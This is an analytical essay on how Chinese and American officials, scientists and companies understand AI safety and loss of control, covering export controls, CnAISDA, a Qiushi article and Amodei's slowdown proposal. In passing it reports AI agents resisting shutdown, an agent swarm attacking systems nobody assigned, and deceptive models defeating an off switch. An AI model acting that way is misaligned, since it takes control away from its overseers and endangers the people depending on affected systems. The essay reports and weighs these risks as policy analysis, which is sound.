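In the essay, Chen probably put first what worries him most, because he was writing in Chinese for officials who regulate the internet and had no need to flatter foreign safety researchers. But his ministry hunts spies and protects the political system. An American counter-intelligence chief asked to list the dangers of AI might also begin with hostile foreigners and leave out extinction, and nobody would conclude that the US government was unaware of that risk. Chen's list shows that a powerful part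 of the Chinese state gives loss of control little attention, but it doesn't show that the science ministry or Xi does the same.

### Human control, and whose

Xi's words are closer to the American concern. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, he spoke of guarding against loss of control (*shikong*, 失控). A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, calls this his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI. The contributor still finds it unclear, from the speech and other policy signals, whether Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks is one hint that they might, since a flaw in a model's design would be an inherent risk.

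Two days after Xi's speech, a Xinhua commentary explained the inherent and secondary risks as matters such as technology ethics, data security and regulation. Its examples were biased algorithms that widen the digital divide, users stuck in narrow information bubbles, and misuse of personal data. The commentary also said that China was working to stop AI from getting out of control and harming human welfare, but not how that might happen. It offers little support for the hope that Xi meant misaligned superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

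Lee responds to Xi's call for human control by asking "whose control?" An American engineer would take the phrase to mean preventing a machine from acting on its own, but a Party official could just as well mean keeping AI out of the hands of a foreign company, a criminal or a dissident. The two meanings overlap, since an AI that nobody controls is also outside the Party's control. But a model that perfectly obeys a Uyghur activist is under human control in the engineer's sense and might not be in the official's.

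Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Americans in the field have long judged each new result and safety incident by whether artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most mental work, is close. China's political leaders have not been drawn to that conclusion for years and look at new evidence without it in mind. He adds that this doesn't make the safety researchers wrong. On this account, officials need not mean something else by safety, and Chinese views could change with the evidence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, was warning that AI could threaten human survival.

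### Why a strong state might not fear a rogue AI

In September 2026, Lily Kuo reported from Beijing on the belief that the state could simply shut down a rogue AI. That belief partly explains why some officials rank loss of control so low among their concerns. The Straits Times also reports that warnings of an AI doomsday feel remote and distinctly Western to many in China.

The usual argument about loss of control is that an AI might come to pursue goals nobody gave it, and that people might then be unable to stop it. An official who trusts that an AI can always be switched off can accept the first claim as an ordinary industrial risk, because he rejects the second. An American researcher sees stopping an AI as a technical problem, but the official sees it as a question of authority, and the Chinese state has more authority over its networks, power stations and companies than most governments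 do.

If the state can always stop a machine, as this way of thinking assumes, the remaining threats are people who misuse machines, such as hackers, spies and rumour-mongers, and police know how to deal with them. Most of the risks on Chen's list involve a human adversary.

Deterrence may even make a rogue AI less likely. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, Brian Hengesbaugh, an American lawyer who specialises in data and cybersecurity, asks what would happen to a Chinese developer whose AI agent escaped its test environment and hacked a government agency. He guesses that the developer "probably wouldn't fare very well", and concludes that one-party rule gives China its own reason to restrain the technology. Fear of punishment should make developers careful about failures they can foresee, but it does less to prevent failures that nobody expects.

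The belief in an off switch has other weaknesses. Someone has to notice the problem before giving the order, and a model able to deceive its developers might give them no reason to. Cutting the power in one country would not stop copies running in another, and Chinese companies have released many open-weight models. Shutting AI down would also do more harm as people come to depend on it. Chen put the number of people using AI products in China at more than 500 million in June 2026. Lee says the government's "AI+" plan aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. By then, a nationwide blackout that looks simple today could stop hospitals and payments.

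Some Chinese experts never shared this confidence. Fang Binxing, the computer scientist often called the father of China's internet censorship system, presumably knows better than most what an internet blackout can do. He wrote in 2020 that AI systems might one day defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. At an unofficial meeting in 2023, scientists from China and the West called for rapid and safe ways to shut down a dangerous AI system "including all copies," and for governments to cooperate to create and preserve that ability. Their call to create it suggests that they did not think anyone had it yet.

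The official's view has some basis. Today's largest models need big data centres, so a government that can close those centres has a real remedy against a rogue model at home. But a rogue American model would be on servers that Beijing cannot reach, so even an official who fully trusts China's ability to shut down its own models has a reason to want early warning from Washington.

### How much the two sides share

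In 2024 Akash Wasil, of Georgetown University, and Tim Durgin, an independent researcher, tried to measure the overlap by collecting public statements from both countries. They searched in simplified Chinese for the usual term for artificial general intelligence, then for related terms that turned up, such as "existential risk" and "alignment." They gave priority to officials and to senior academics who advise the government. Durgin translated the statements that had no English version. The American search was similar and focused on policymakers and on testimony to government bodies.

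Wasil and Durgin found that experts in both countries worried about runaway self-improvement and about systems that escape human control. In one paper, Peking University computer scientists called catastrophe the default result of an intelligence explosion. Both sides also showed interest in testing, common standards and cooperation. Only the Chinese material dealt with speech that offends socialist values. It also stressed equal access to AI for all countries, while the American material gave more space to the new US AI Safety Institute's role in setting standards.

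Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were bound to find some, and they did not try to measure how common such views were. They say themselves that their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive. Most of the vivid Chinese warnings they quote came from academics, with the 2024 security requirements as the main official exception. The comparison therefore shows that influential people in China can describe the same danger in the same terms as Americans, but it is much weaker evidence of what ministers think. The American half of the comparison is also out of date. It includes senators who wanted to prepare for extreme risks, but Lee recounts that in September 2026 President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy."

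The overlap varies by risk. In the table, "American side" means safety researchers and the lawmakers who have taken up their concerns.

| Risk | American side | Chinese side | Who calls it safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons | A leading catastrophic risk | In the internet regulator's latest framework, but not among Chen's six | Both |
| Cyberattacks | A leading catastrophic risk | Second on Chen's list | Both |
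| Loss of control | The central worry of many researchers | In the regulator's framework and Xi's 2026 speech, but not among Chen's six | Both, with unequal weight |
| Deepfakes | Usually a matter of fraud, sexual abuse or elections | Part of the first risk on Chen's list, as a cause of unrest | Both to some extent, for different reasons |
| Political speech | Not a safety matter | First among the 31 risks in the 2025 standards | China only |

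The two positions in the last row contradict each other. Colville points out that one Western list of catastrophic AI risks includes authoritarian governments using AI to manipulate information and shape public opinion. On that view, what the Chinese regulator calls a safety measure is itself one of the dangers. No wording could reconcile the two positions, so negotiators would have to leave the subject out.

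Both governments might readily sign a promise to fight AI-made disinformation yet disagree about what it covers. Americans would think of forged videos and cloned voices, while Chen's ministry would also count true but unwelcome news as harmful information if AI had helped write it.

### Agreeing on the part that is shared

Thorbecke argues that negotiators can work on a danger both sides recognize even if they rank it differently, and cites a case from September 2026. Calif, a small security company in California, used AI tools to build a simulated attack on WeChat, the app that more than a billion people use for messages, payments and business. The attack could take over an account in seconds, and the victim saw only an incoming call from a contact. Calif told Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Bruce Dang of Calif said that Tencent's engineers were responsive and the flaws were "quickly fixed."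 The two companies did not have to agree on what *anquan* means or whether AI might end humanity to do this.

The case was an easy one because it involved two companies, the flaw was in a Chinese product, and Tencent had good reason to want it fixed. Intelligence services on both sides might prefer to keep secret a flaw they found in the other side's systems. Still, the case shows that people who disagree about the largest risks can share information about a smaller one. A later column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), proposes direct channels through which companies and researchers in the two countries could share such information regularly.

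Chinese policy scholars have a similar list of shared problems. Tsinghua CISS names AI-enabled cyber operations, biological research, autonomous weapons and large-scale disinformation as areas where trouble in one country can quickly spread to others. Apart from disinformation, an American negotiator could accept that list with few changes.

Agreement on the shared part would depend heavily on wording. A promise to warn the other side about any model that helps design a pathogen, or that copies itself onto outside servers, means much the same in both languages. But a promise to report "AI safety incidents" means different things in each, so a Chinese official could report in good faith that an American chatbot had discussed the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

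## The view that the concern is real and growing

Some analysts of China think influential scientists there do fear advanced AI and that the leadership has begun to take up their warnings. In November 2026 Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, wrote in the Financial Times that she often hears Western commentators claim that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China only wants to protect the Communist Party. She thinks people use this claim as an excuse to block new safeguards in the United States.

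Sacks agrees that censorship is central to how China regulates AI. Her main example of wider concern is a September 2026 report on frontier AI risks with ties to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator whose standards put socialist values first. The report covers attacks on power, transport and health systems, as well as a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. It follows a new framework from China's main standards body. That framework addresses recent incidents, including AI agents resisting attempts to switch them off. Both documents are evidence that the regulator cares about more than political speech, but neither shows that it will do much about the dangers described.

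### Four people who warn

The fear is easiest to show among senior scientists, because some of them have repeated it for years. Andrew Yao, who has the highest standing among them, leads two institutes at Tsinghua University, and the undergraduate programme named after him has trained many founders of Chinese AI companies. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) quote the speech in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper that draws on dozens of interviews. State media cover the conference heavily, so Yao was speaking to a Chinese audience as well as to foreigners.

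Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. That year he also signed an open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments. He repeated his warning about extinction in July 2026 at the World Peace Forum in Beijing, by which time he held a chair at Renmin University and directed the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Guancha, a popular Chinese news site, used his words as the headline of its report, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

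Xue Lan is a policy scholar, not a computer scientist, and his warnings are drier. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and is dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua. In 2024 he and Yao helped write an article in the journal Science that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. He also led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that called AI safety a global public good. In October 2026 Xue argued that global AI governance had moved that year from forming a consensus to building institutions.

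Zhou Bowen heads the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops models and tests them for dangerous abilities. In 2024 he proposed that safety should improve in step with capability, and called the idea the AI-45° law after the diagonal on a chart of the two. This message is more comfortable for the government than Yao's because it lets capability keep rising as long as safety keeps up.

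Yao and Zeng seem to have little to gain by pretending to be concerned. Both were eminent before they took up AI safety, and they have said much the same thing in China as abroad. But four prominent people may not be typical even of Chinese scientists, let alone officials.

### How a warning might reach the leadership

Yao is unusually well connected to the leadership, since Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. Professors at Peking University and Tsinghua have advised on AI regulations. Experts also lecture at study sessions for the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders. The computer scientist Gao Wen gave the first lecture on AI in 2018 and has since spoken more about safety and alignment.

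In an interview with Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Matt Sheehan said "we don't really know" what China's leaders understand about AI. He had not seen Yao's name among the Politburo's lecturers, though he would not have been surprised to find it there. He thought outsiders had to infer from circumstantial evidence whether Yao's message was getting through.

Some of that evidence is in official wording. In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI. According to Singer and colleagues, the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi repeated almost the same list in his Shanghai speech in July 2026 and added that AI must stay under human control. An August article in People's Daily quoted the passage in full. Lower officials and state media repeat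 these phrases because they show what the leadership wants, so a phrase that passes from a study session into a speech by Xi has become policy language.

Officials have adopted less of the scientists' own vocabulary. The wording about monitoring and warning could apply equally to floods or chemical plants, and it mentions neither extinction nor models that deceive people. Diplomats have used more vivid language. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button.

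The ambassador's remark appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page collection of such statements from July 2026. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. A halt would need China's participation, so MIRI has a reason to find Beijing willing. The quotations are useful, but the selection favours evidence that China is willing to cooperate. The paper quotes Xi's call for human control and stops just before his complaint about countries that stretch the concept of national security. It also traces China's willingness to cooperate to the 2017 national AI plan, but Alex Colville found that this plan lists China's international standing first among the benefits of AI.

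Most of the officials in the collection ask for rules, frameworks and UN discussions. Nearly all the statements about superintelligence and extinction come from Yao, Zeng and other academics. MIRI has good evidence that Chinese leaders want to take part in AI governance and that some of their advisers are frightened, but much less evidence that the leaders themselves are frightened.

### How the scientists got an institute

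CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, shows what these advisers have achieved. At the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which China attended, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to study the risks of advanced AI. According to Singer and colleagues, a small group of Chinese experts then began to want one for China. When the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists spoke in favour.

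A month later the Party's Third Plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai began to compete for the role. Some set up institutes, and websites appeared that purported to represent China's official one. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese "development and safety research network." CnAISDA finally made its debut in February 2025, at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. (MIRI's collection gives June 2025, which is when the Carnegie paper came out.)

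The government did not have to choose a winner, because CnAISDA is a network of bodies that already existed. They include:

- Tsinghua University, which supplies several of the leading figures as well as CnAISDA's address and telephone number.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre. The United States has put it on a trade blacklist, which could complicate American contact with the whole network.
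- The Shanghai AI Laboratory.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry that also tests models.
- The China Center for Information Industry Development, also under the industry ministry. It has done little on AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for economic development.

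CnAISDA can represent China in discussions with other countries' institutes and advise the government, but in June 2025 it showed few signs of doing more. It did not test models itself, though some of its members did, and it had no power to impose rules on developers. It also appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and soon had more than 100 employees. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, wrote that CnAISDA had government support but did not say which ministry provided it.

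CnAISDA's website was only in English, which suggests that the organisation was built for foreigners. Its name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. However, the proposals it handed out in Paris mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and the Chinese text has the equivalent phrase, so Chinese readers get the same warning.

Singer and colleagues think that CnAISDA's founders are sincerely concerned about AI safety, but that the Party probably backed them mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. If that is right, the scientists used the Party's diplomatic interest, which they did not share, to get an institution they wanted. A critic who called CnAISDA a diplomatic front would then be largely right about why the state approved it but wrong about the people inside it.

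### Western warnings in Chinese

Ordinary readers in China also encounter these fears through translations and summaries of American essays. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports a study by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI of 61 pieces from mainland China about four such works: Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks and others, the scenario "AI 2027", and Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". All four predict superintelligence within a few years.

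"AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each drew more than 20 Chinese articles and probably over a million readers. About 85 percent of the 61 pieces took no position, and the researcher found the coverage generally serious and sympathetic. One user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

The Chinese versions often left out what the originals said about China. All four works discuss competition between the United States and China at length, but only 43 percent of the Chinese pieces mentioned it, and only 18 percent of those on Amodei's essay did. Amodei treats the Communist Party as a grave threat because AI could help it build a totalitarian state. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly the whole essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Party. A headhunting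 firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities." AI Frontiers attributes such changes mostly to self-censorship by writers and editors, since the originals are freely available in China and some outlets discussed the passages about the country.

These edits are a rough guide to what Chinese editors consider risky to print. The editors cut criticism of the Party but kept the claim that AI might escape human control, so they evidently did not expect trouble for repeating it. State media have carried similar claims. On 10 September 2026 Guangming Online ran a Global Times report, which Cowhig translated, about three Anthropic researchers who warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Chinese newspapers can apparently report such warnings, though the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown days later.

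The study does not show what officials believe. Only one state outlet and one state-backed think tank covered any of the four works, and a neutral summary is not an endorsement. A link to policy is plausible because Sheehan's research on earlier regulations found that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers study foreign debates and bring ideas from them into rule-making. However, nobody has yet traced a specific rule on frontier AI to a particular essay.

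The editing could also cause misunderstandings. A Chinese engineer who read only the cut version would know that Amodei fears rogue AI but might wonder why he also wants to keep chips from China. An official who read the original would know that Amodei counts the Party among the dangers.

### The article in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, a long article in three parts. A single sentence in the first part caught foreign attention. After describing forged recordings of politicians, AI-driven attacks on city water and power systems, and weapons that could escalate a war by mistake, Qing Yuan writes that it is "even more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in the course of an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop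 goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

This is close to the standard American account of loss of control, a risk that Chen Yixin, the security minister, had left off his list two months earlier. *Qiushi* emphasized loss of control more than deepfakes.

Readers disagree about how much the sentence means. Jacques Thibodeau, who writes about AI safety as jacquesthibs, reports that Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The byline doesn't show which reading is right, because "Qing Yuan" is listed without an office or affiliation and may be a collective pen name, which Party publications often use.

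The translation is also disputed. Some Chinese readers take the Chinese term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), to mean a looser "intelligence burst", a period of fast progress rather than a runaway loop in which AI improves itself. That reading would change the mechanism but not the threat, because the words about stray goals and human survival would still be in the sentence.

On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter version that left out the later parts on export controls and remedies but kept the sentence word for word, so the editors evidently did not regard it as a slip.

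A sceptic would find the most to question in the article's remedies. Qing Yuan wants better tools for detecting risks, red lines, and room for industry to experiment, but does not call for a slowdown. Qing Yuan also blames unnamed countries for splitting supply chains with export controls, and recommends starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A sceptic might expect someone who thought human survival was at stake to put that danger first. Qing Yuan's answer is that rival governments cannot yet agree on the hard subjects and need to build trust on easier ones. Many Western diplomats would say the same, though this approach leaves the most alarming danger until last.

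The warning may also have been meant to make Beijing look responsible, since the article came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. But Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn how the leadership thinks, so an insincere warning there could mislead the Party's own people. It is therefore better evidence of real concern than a speech in Geneva, though much weaker evidence than a decision to act.

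### Whether leaders have to expect superintelligence

Some Americans consider all this irrelevant because, they say, China's leaders do not expect superintelligence and so cannot be afraid of it. In September 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson spent two weeks asking a dozen experts on China and AI about this and related questions. He had kept hearing people in the AI industry argue that America cannot slow down because China will not, and he writes that many of them began their defense of American strategy with "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" His account is anecdotal, but it is a reason to ask how well founded their certainty is.

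The experts disagreed, at least about companies. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take human-level AI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say that general AI is their goal, and a leaked transcript from May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to it. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans more often imagine sudden, explosive progress in software. Qian connects the difference to China's strength in robotics and shortage of chips.

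The companies' ambition to build advanced AI does not make them afraid of it. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AI that matches people but not in AI that far exceeds them. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea." American safety researchers regard self-improvement as one of the most dangerous prospects in the field. Chorzempa says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American work on alignment and security. If so, they may sincerely believe in the risk and still leave others to address it.

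Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as something that will improve a huge number of industries, and that it is now by far the technology the leadership cares about most. Nothing in that account suggests the leaders expect superintelligence. The sentence in *Qiushi* is the best evidence that they do, but it only describes a possibility.

But people can fear something they don't expect to happen. A minister who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent does not expect one, but he has ample reason to pay for monitoring and to want a phone call if an American model escaped. A 2 percent chance would probably not persuade him to give up a year of economic growth. So the objection does not rule out that Chinese leaders are worried, but it is still a good reason to doubt that they would give up much to reduce the risk.

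An AI does not have to be superintelligent to escape human control. An ordinary AI agent that copied itself through a power company's network could do great harm. A government might come to fear such accidents first, from experience, and the larger danger of superintelligence only later.

### How China changed its mind about climate

In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology and industrial policy, argues that China's leaders viewed climate change with suspicion, as mostly somebody else's problem, until the late 2000s, and then became convinced of the risk. He thinks they could come to take large-scale AI risks seriously in the same way, without first being convinced that superintelligence is near.

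China was a founding member of the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but for years it resisted binding emissions cuts. Its economy was short of electricity, with peak demand often 10 to 20 percent above supply. Some commentators wrote of a Western "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China. Their 2006 report found that climate change was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. In 2011 clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan, and public denial of climate change largely stopped, possibly in part because of censorship.

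Chan infers from China's later actions that its officials' belief in climate change was real. He says worry about imported oil and gas could explain China's solar panels and electric cars, but not its effort to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, or to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. The inference is reasonable, though China still burns more than half of the world's coal, and selling clean technology abroad is also a motive.

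The early part of the climate story fits AI well. Chinese commentators now call American proposals for an AI slowdown a plot to keep China behind, much as others once did with carbon cuts. China has again joined the international discussions while avoiding limits on its own growth. Chan therefore argues that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority, not a foreign demand. The regulator's September 2026 risk report may be a small step in that direction.

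The later part of the comparison with climate policy fits less well. Farmers could see droughts, and the government could measure them, but there is no comparable record of harm from AI that escapes control. Cyberattacks come closest, so China might become convinced of that risk much sooner than the risk of extinction. Climate policy also gave China an industry to build and reduced its need for foreign oil. Safety research can help sell AI, but holding back a powerful model has no similar benefit. China's change on climate also took about twenty years, and there may be less time to act on AI.

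The timing of President Hu Jintao's best-known speech on climate change, as Chan recounts it, bears on how Americans should read Chinese officials. Hu gave the speech in 2007, the year after the twelve agencies of his own government reported that the danger to China was real. He said that rich countries should cut emissions first, and that the economy was the foremost priority for developing countries. He was bargaining over who should pay, but an American listener could easily have concluded that he did not believe in the danger.

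## Why Chinese officials and researchers doubt the American side

The Chinese complaint about American AI policy is also partly about who should make the sacrifices. Leaders of American AI labs ask for restraint in a field their country leads, while their government restricts China's access to the chips it needs to catch up. Chinese officials, state media and some Chinese researchers conclude that Americans use "safety" as a pretext for keeping their lead. The example they discussed most in 2026 was Amodei's 12 September essay, which proposed a slowdown less than two weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump.

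### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been doing more and more of the work of building its own successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

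Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and find ways to check compliance. China enters at this last step, although Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

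*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) recounts that he also wanted action against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs without permission. If the United States carried out these measures well, Amodei expected them to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", when he thinks AI will matter most in geopolitics.

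The slowdown and the restrictions are part of the same argument. Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese ones allowed. Suppose, for illustration, that they are eight months ahead. They could then slow down by eight months without falling behind. If chip controls held China back by another ten months, they could slow down by eighteen. An American may see this as a way to gain time for safety research, but a Chinese reader will notice that the extra ten months come from delaying China.

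Amodei opposes letting China lead for reasons of both safety and power. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which he predicted that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take alignment risks that American companies were carefully preventing. Even if nothing went wrong, he thought, those projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

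### The replies from Beijing

On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that all parties should work together on AI and that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. The state-run Global Times had been harsher the day before, saying that the essay might look like a text about global security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China." Stan reports that the commerce ministry also attacked the essay, but the Associated Press connects that ministry's remarks to a separate American accusation about distillation.

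The Global Times then interviewed three Chinese experts for a longer report, which the Party's main newspaper republished in English as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, found it contradictory that Amodei says slowing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation but also wants to slow China down. Xiao Qian, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks Amodei wants to cut Chinese companies off from American technology to protect Anthropic's advantage as cheap Chinese open-source models compete with its closed ones.

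The third expert, Liu Shaoshan, is a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei. He argued that technology companies gain by making AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is. Once people believe that AI will decide the fate of nations, its makers become "strategic infrastructure", with more political influence, higher barriers against competitors and higher valuations. Liu still said that long-term risks deserve to be taken seriously.

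The Global Times picks experts who suit its editorial line, so three interviews don't show how common these views are among Chinese researchers. What Xiang calls a contradiction isn't quite one, since a government can bargain with a rival while trying to stay ahead of it. But China might refuse to bargain on those terms, because accepting a pace set by Washington while the controls stayed in place would help prolong its own disadvantage.

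Some Americans suspect Amodei's motives for the same reasons, so Chinese readers could reach this suspicion without Party doctrine. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public and spoke of a potential market of $30 trillion. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but doubts that the industry should police itself. The Global Times quoted similar remarks from the American and British press, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya's complaint that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic.

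### Chips as a test of good faith

Amodei's requests added to years of American controls, which Xi had in mind in July 2026 when he asked countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, puts the question from Beijing's side: if the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to the computing power that frontier AI needs, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Safety research on the most capable models also requires chips, so a Chinese laboratory short of them has fewer to spare for testing.

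Anthropic has pressed for the controls for some time. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic had already barred users in China from its models, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. In a paper about how AI might look in 2028, Anthropic says democracies must lead and should avoid making it easier for the Communist Party to catch up.

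Anthropic kept lobbying during China's diplomatic campaign. On 16 July, the day of WAICO's signing ceremony in Shanghai, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company wanted tighter export controls. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) points out that OpenAI also restricts access in China while asking for cooperation on safety. A Chinese researcher may not be allowed to open an account with an American laboratory that calls for joint work on safety.

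Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Amodei had asked for a crackdown on remote access two months earlier. There is no evidence that his essay led to the rule, but someone in Beijing who had read the essay as a plan for containment could now point to an official American measure that matched part of it.

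### American policy as seen from China

Even a Chinese official who believed the warning in Amodei's essay would have struggled to find an American government willing to slow down. The day after the essay appeared, President Trump played down calls for him to intervene, said the United States was leading and added that "whoever wins AI, wins." He has argued that stronger regulation could let China overtake America. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ruled out a pause on 8 September, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington.

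Bessent gave no sign of having asked them, though before the summit the Center for American Progress wanted the administration to raise the subject with Beijing in earnest. His remark also makes Chinese conduct the reason for American speed, even though Chinese models are behind and American companies set the pace. Washington hasn't shown much interest in international rules either. Werbach wrote in 2025 of its contempt for global AI governance, which is hard for Beijing to reconcile with American complaints that China does not take the dangers seriously.

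The laboratories look no more consistent. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces his post and a reply from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

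American sceptics ask whether Chinese officials would give up anything to reduce the risk they describe, and people in Beijing can ask the same about an American laboratory. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks is a large sacrifice for a company in a close race, so the delay is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says, although by the forecasters' estimate it did almost nothing to reduce the danger.

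### What Americans answer

One American answer is that Amodei does not speak for the United States. Stan notes that Beijing treated a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. The objection is fair on the slowdown, since the president had no interest in one. It is much less convincing on chips, where Amodei mostly wanted the government to continue or enforce its existing policies.

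Amodei's defenders can also say that he hid nothing. Well before he called for a slowdown, he wrote an essay in favour of export controls, which he discussed early in 2025 with ChinaTalk, an American newsletter and podcast on China and technology. He says he wants to widen the American lead, and told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China." So he did not invent the safety argument to disguise containment. Chinese critics are right that both positions suit his company, but that does not make either insincere, any more than it does China's own appeals.

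The weakest part of Amodei's case is his prediction about Chinese projects. Shultz, an American journalist, objects that Amodei implied without evidence that people in China do not care about losing control of AI, and that he was too kind to American companies. OpenAI had just disclosed six more examples of worrying behaviour by its models. Yao and Zeng plainly care about losing control, and the Chinese regulator's latest framework shows the same concern. Amodei may still be right about what Chinese companies would do if they took the lead, which depends more on their conduct than on what scientists have said.

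#### Whether controls and cooperation can go together

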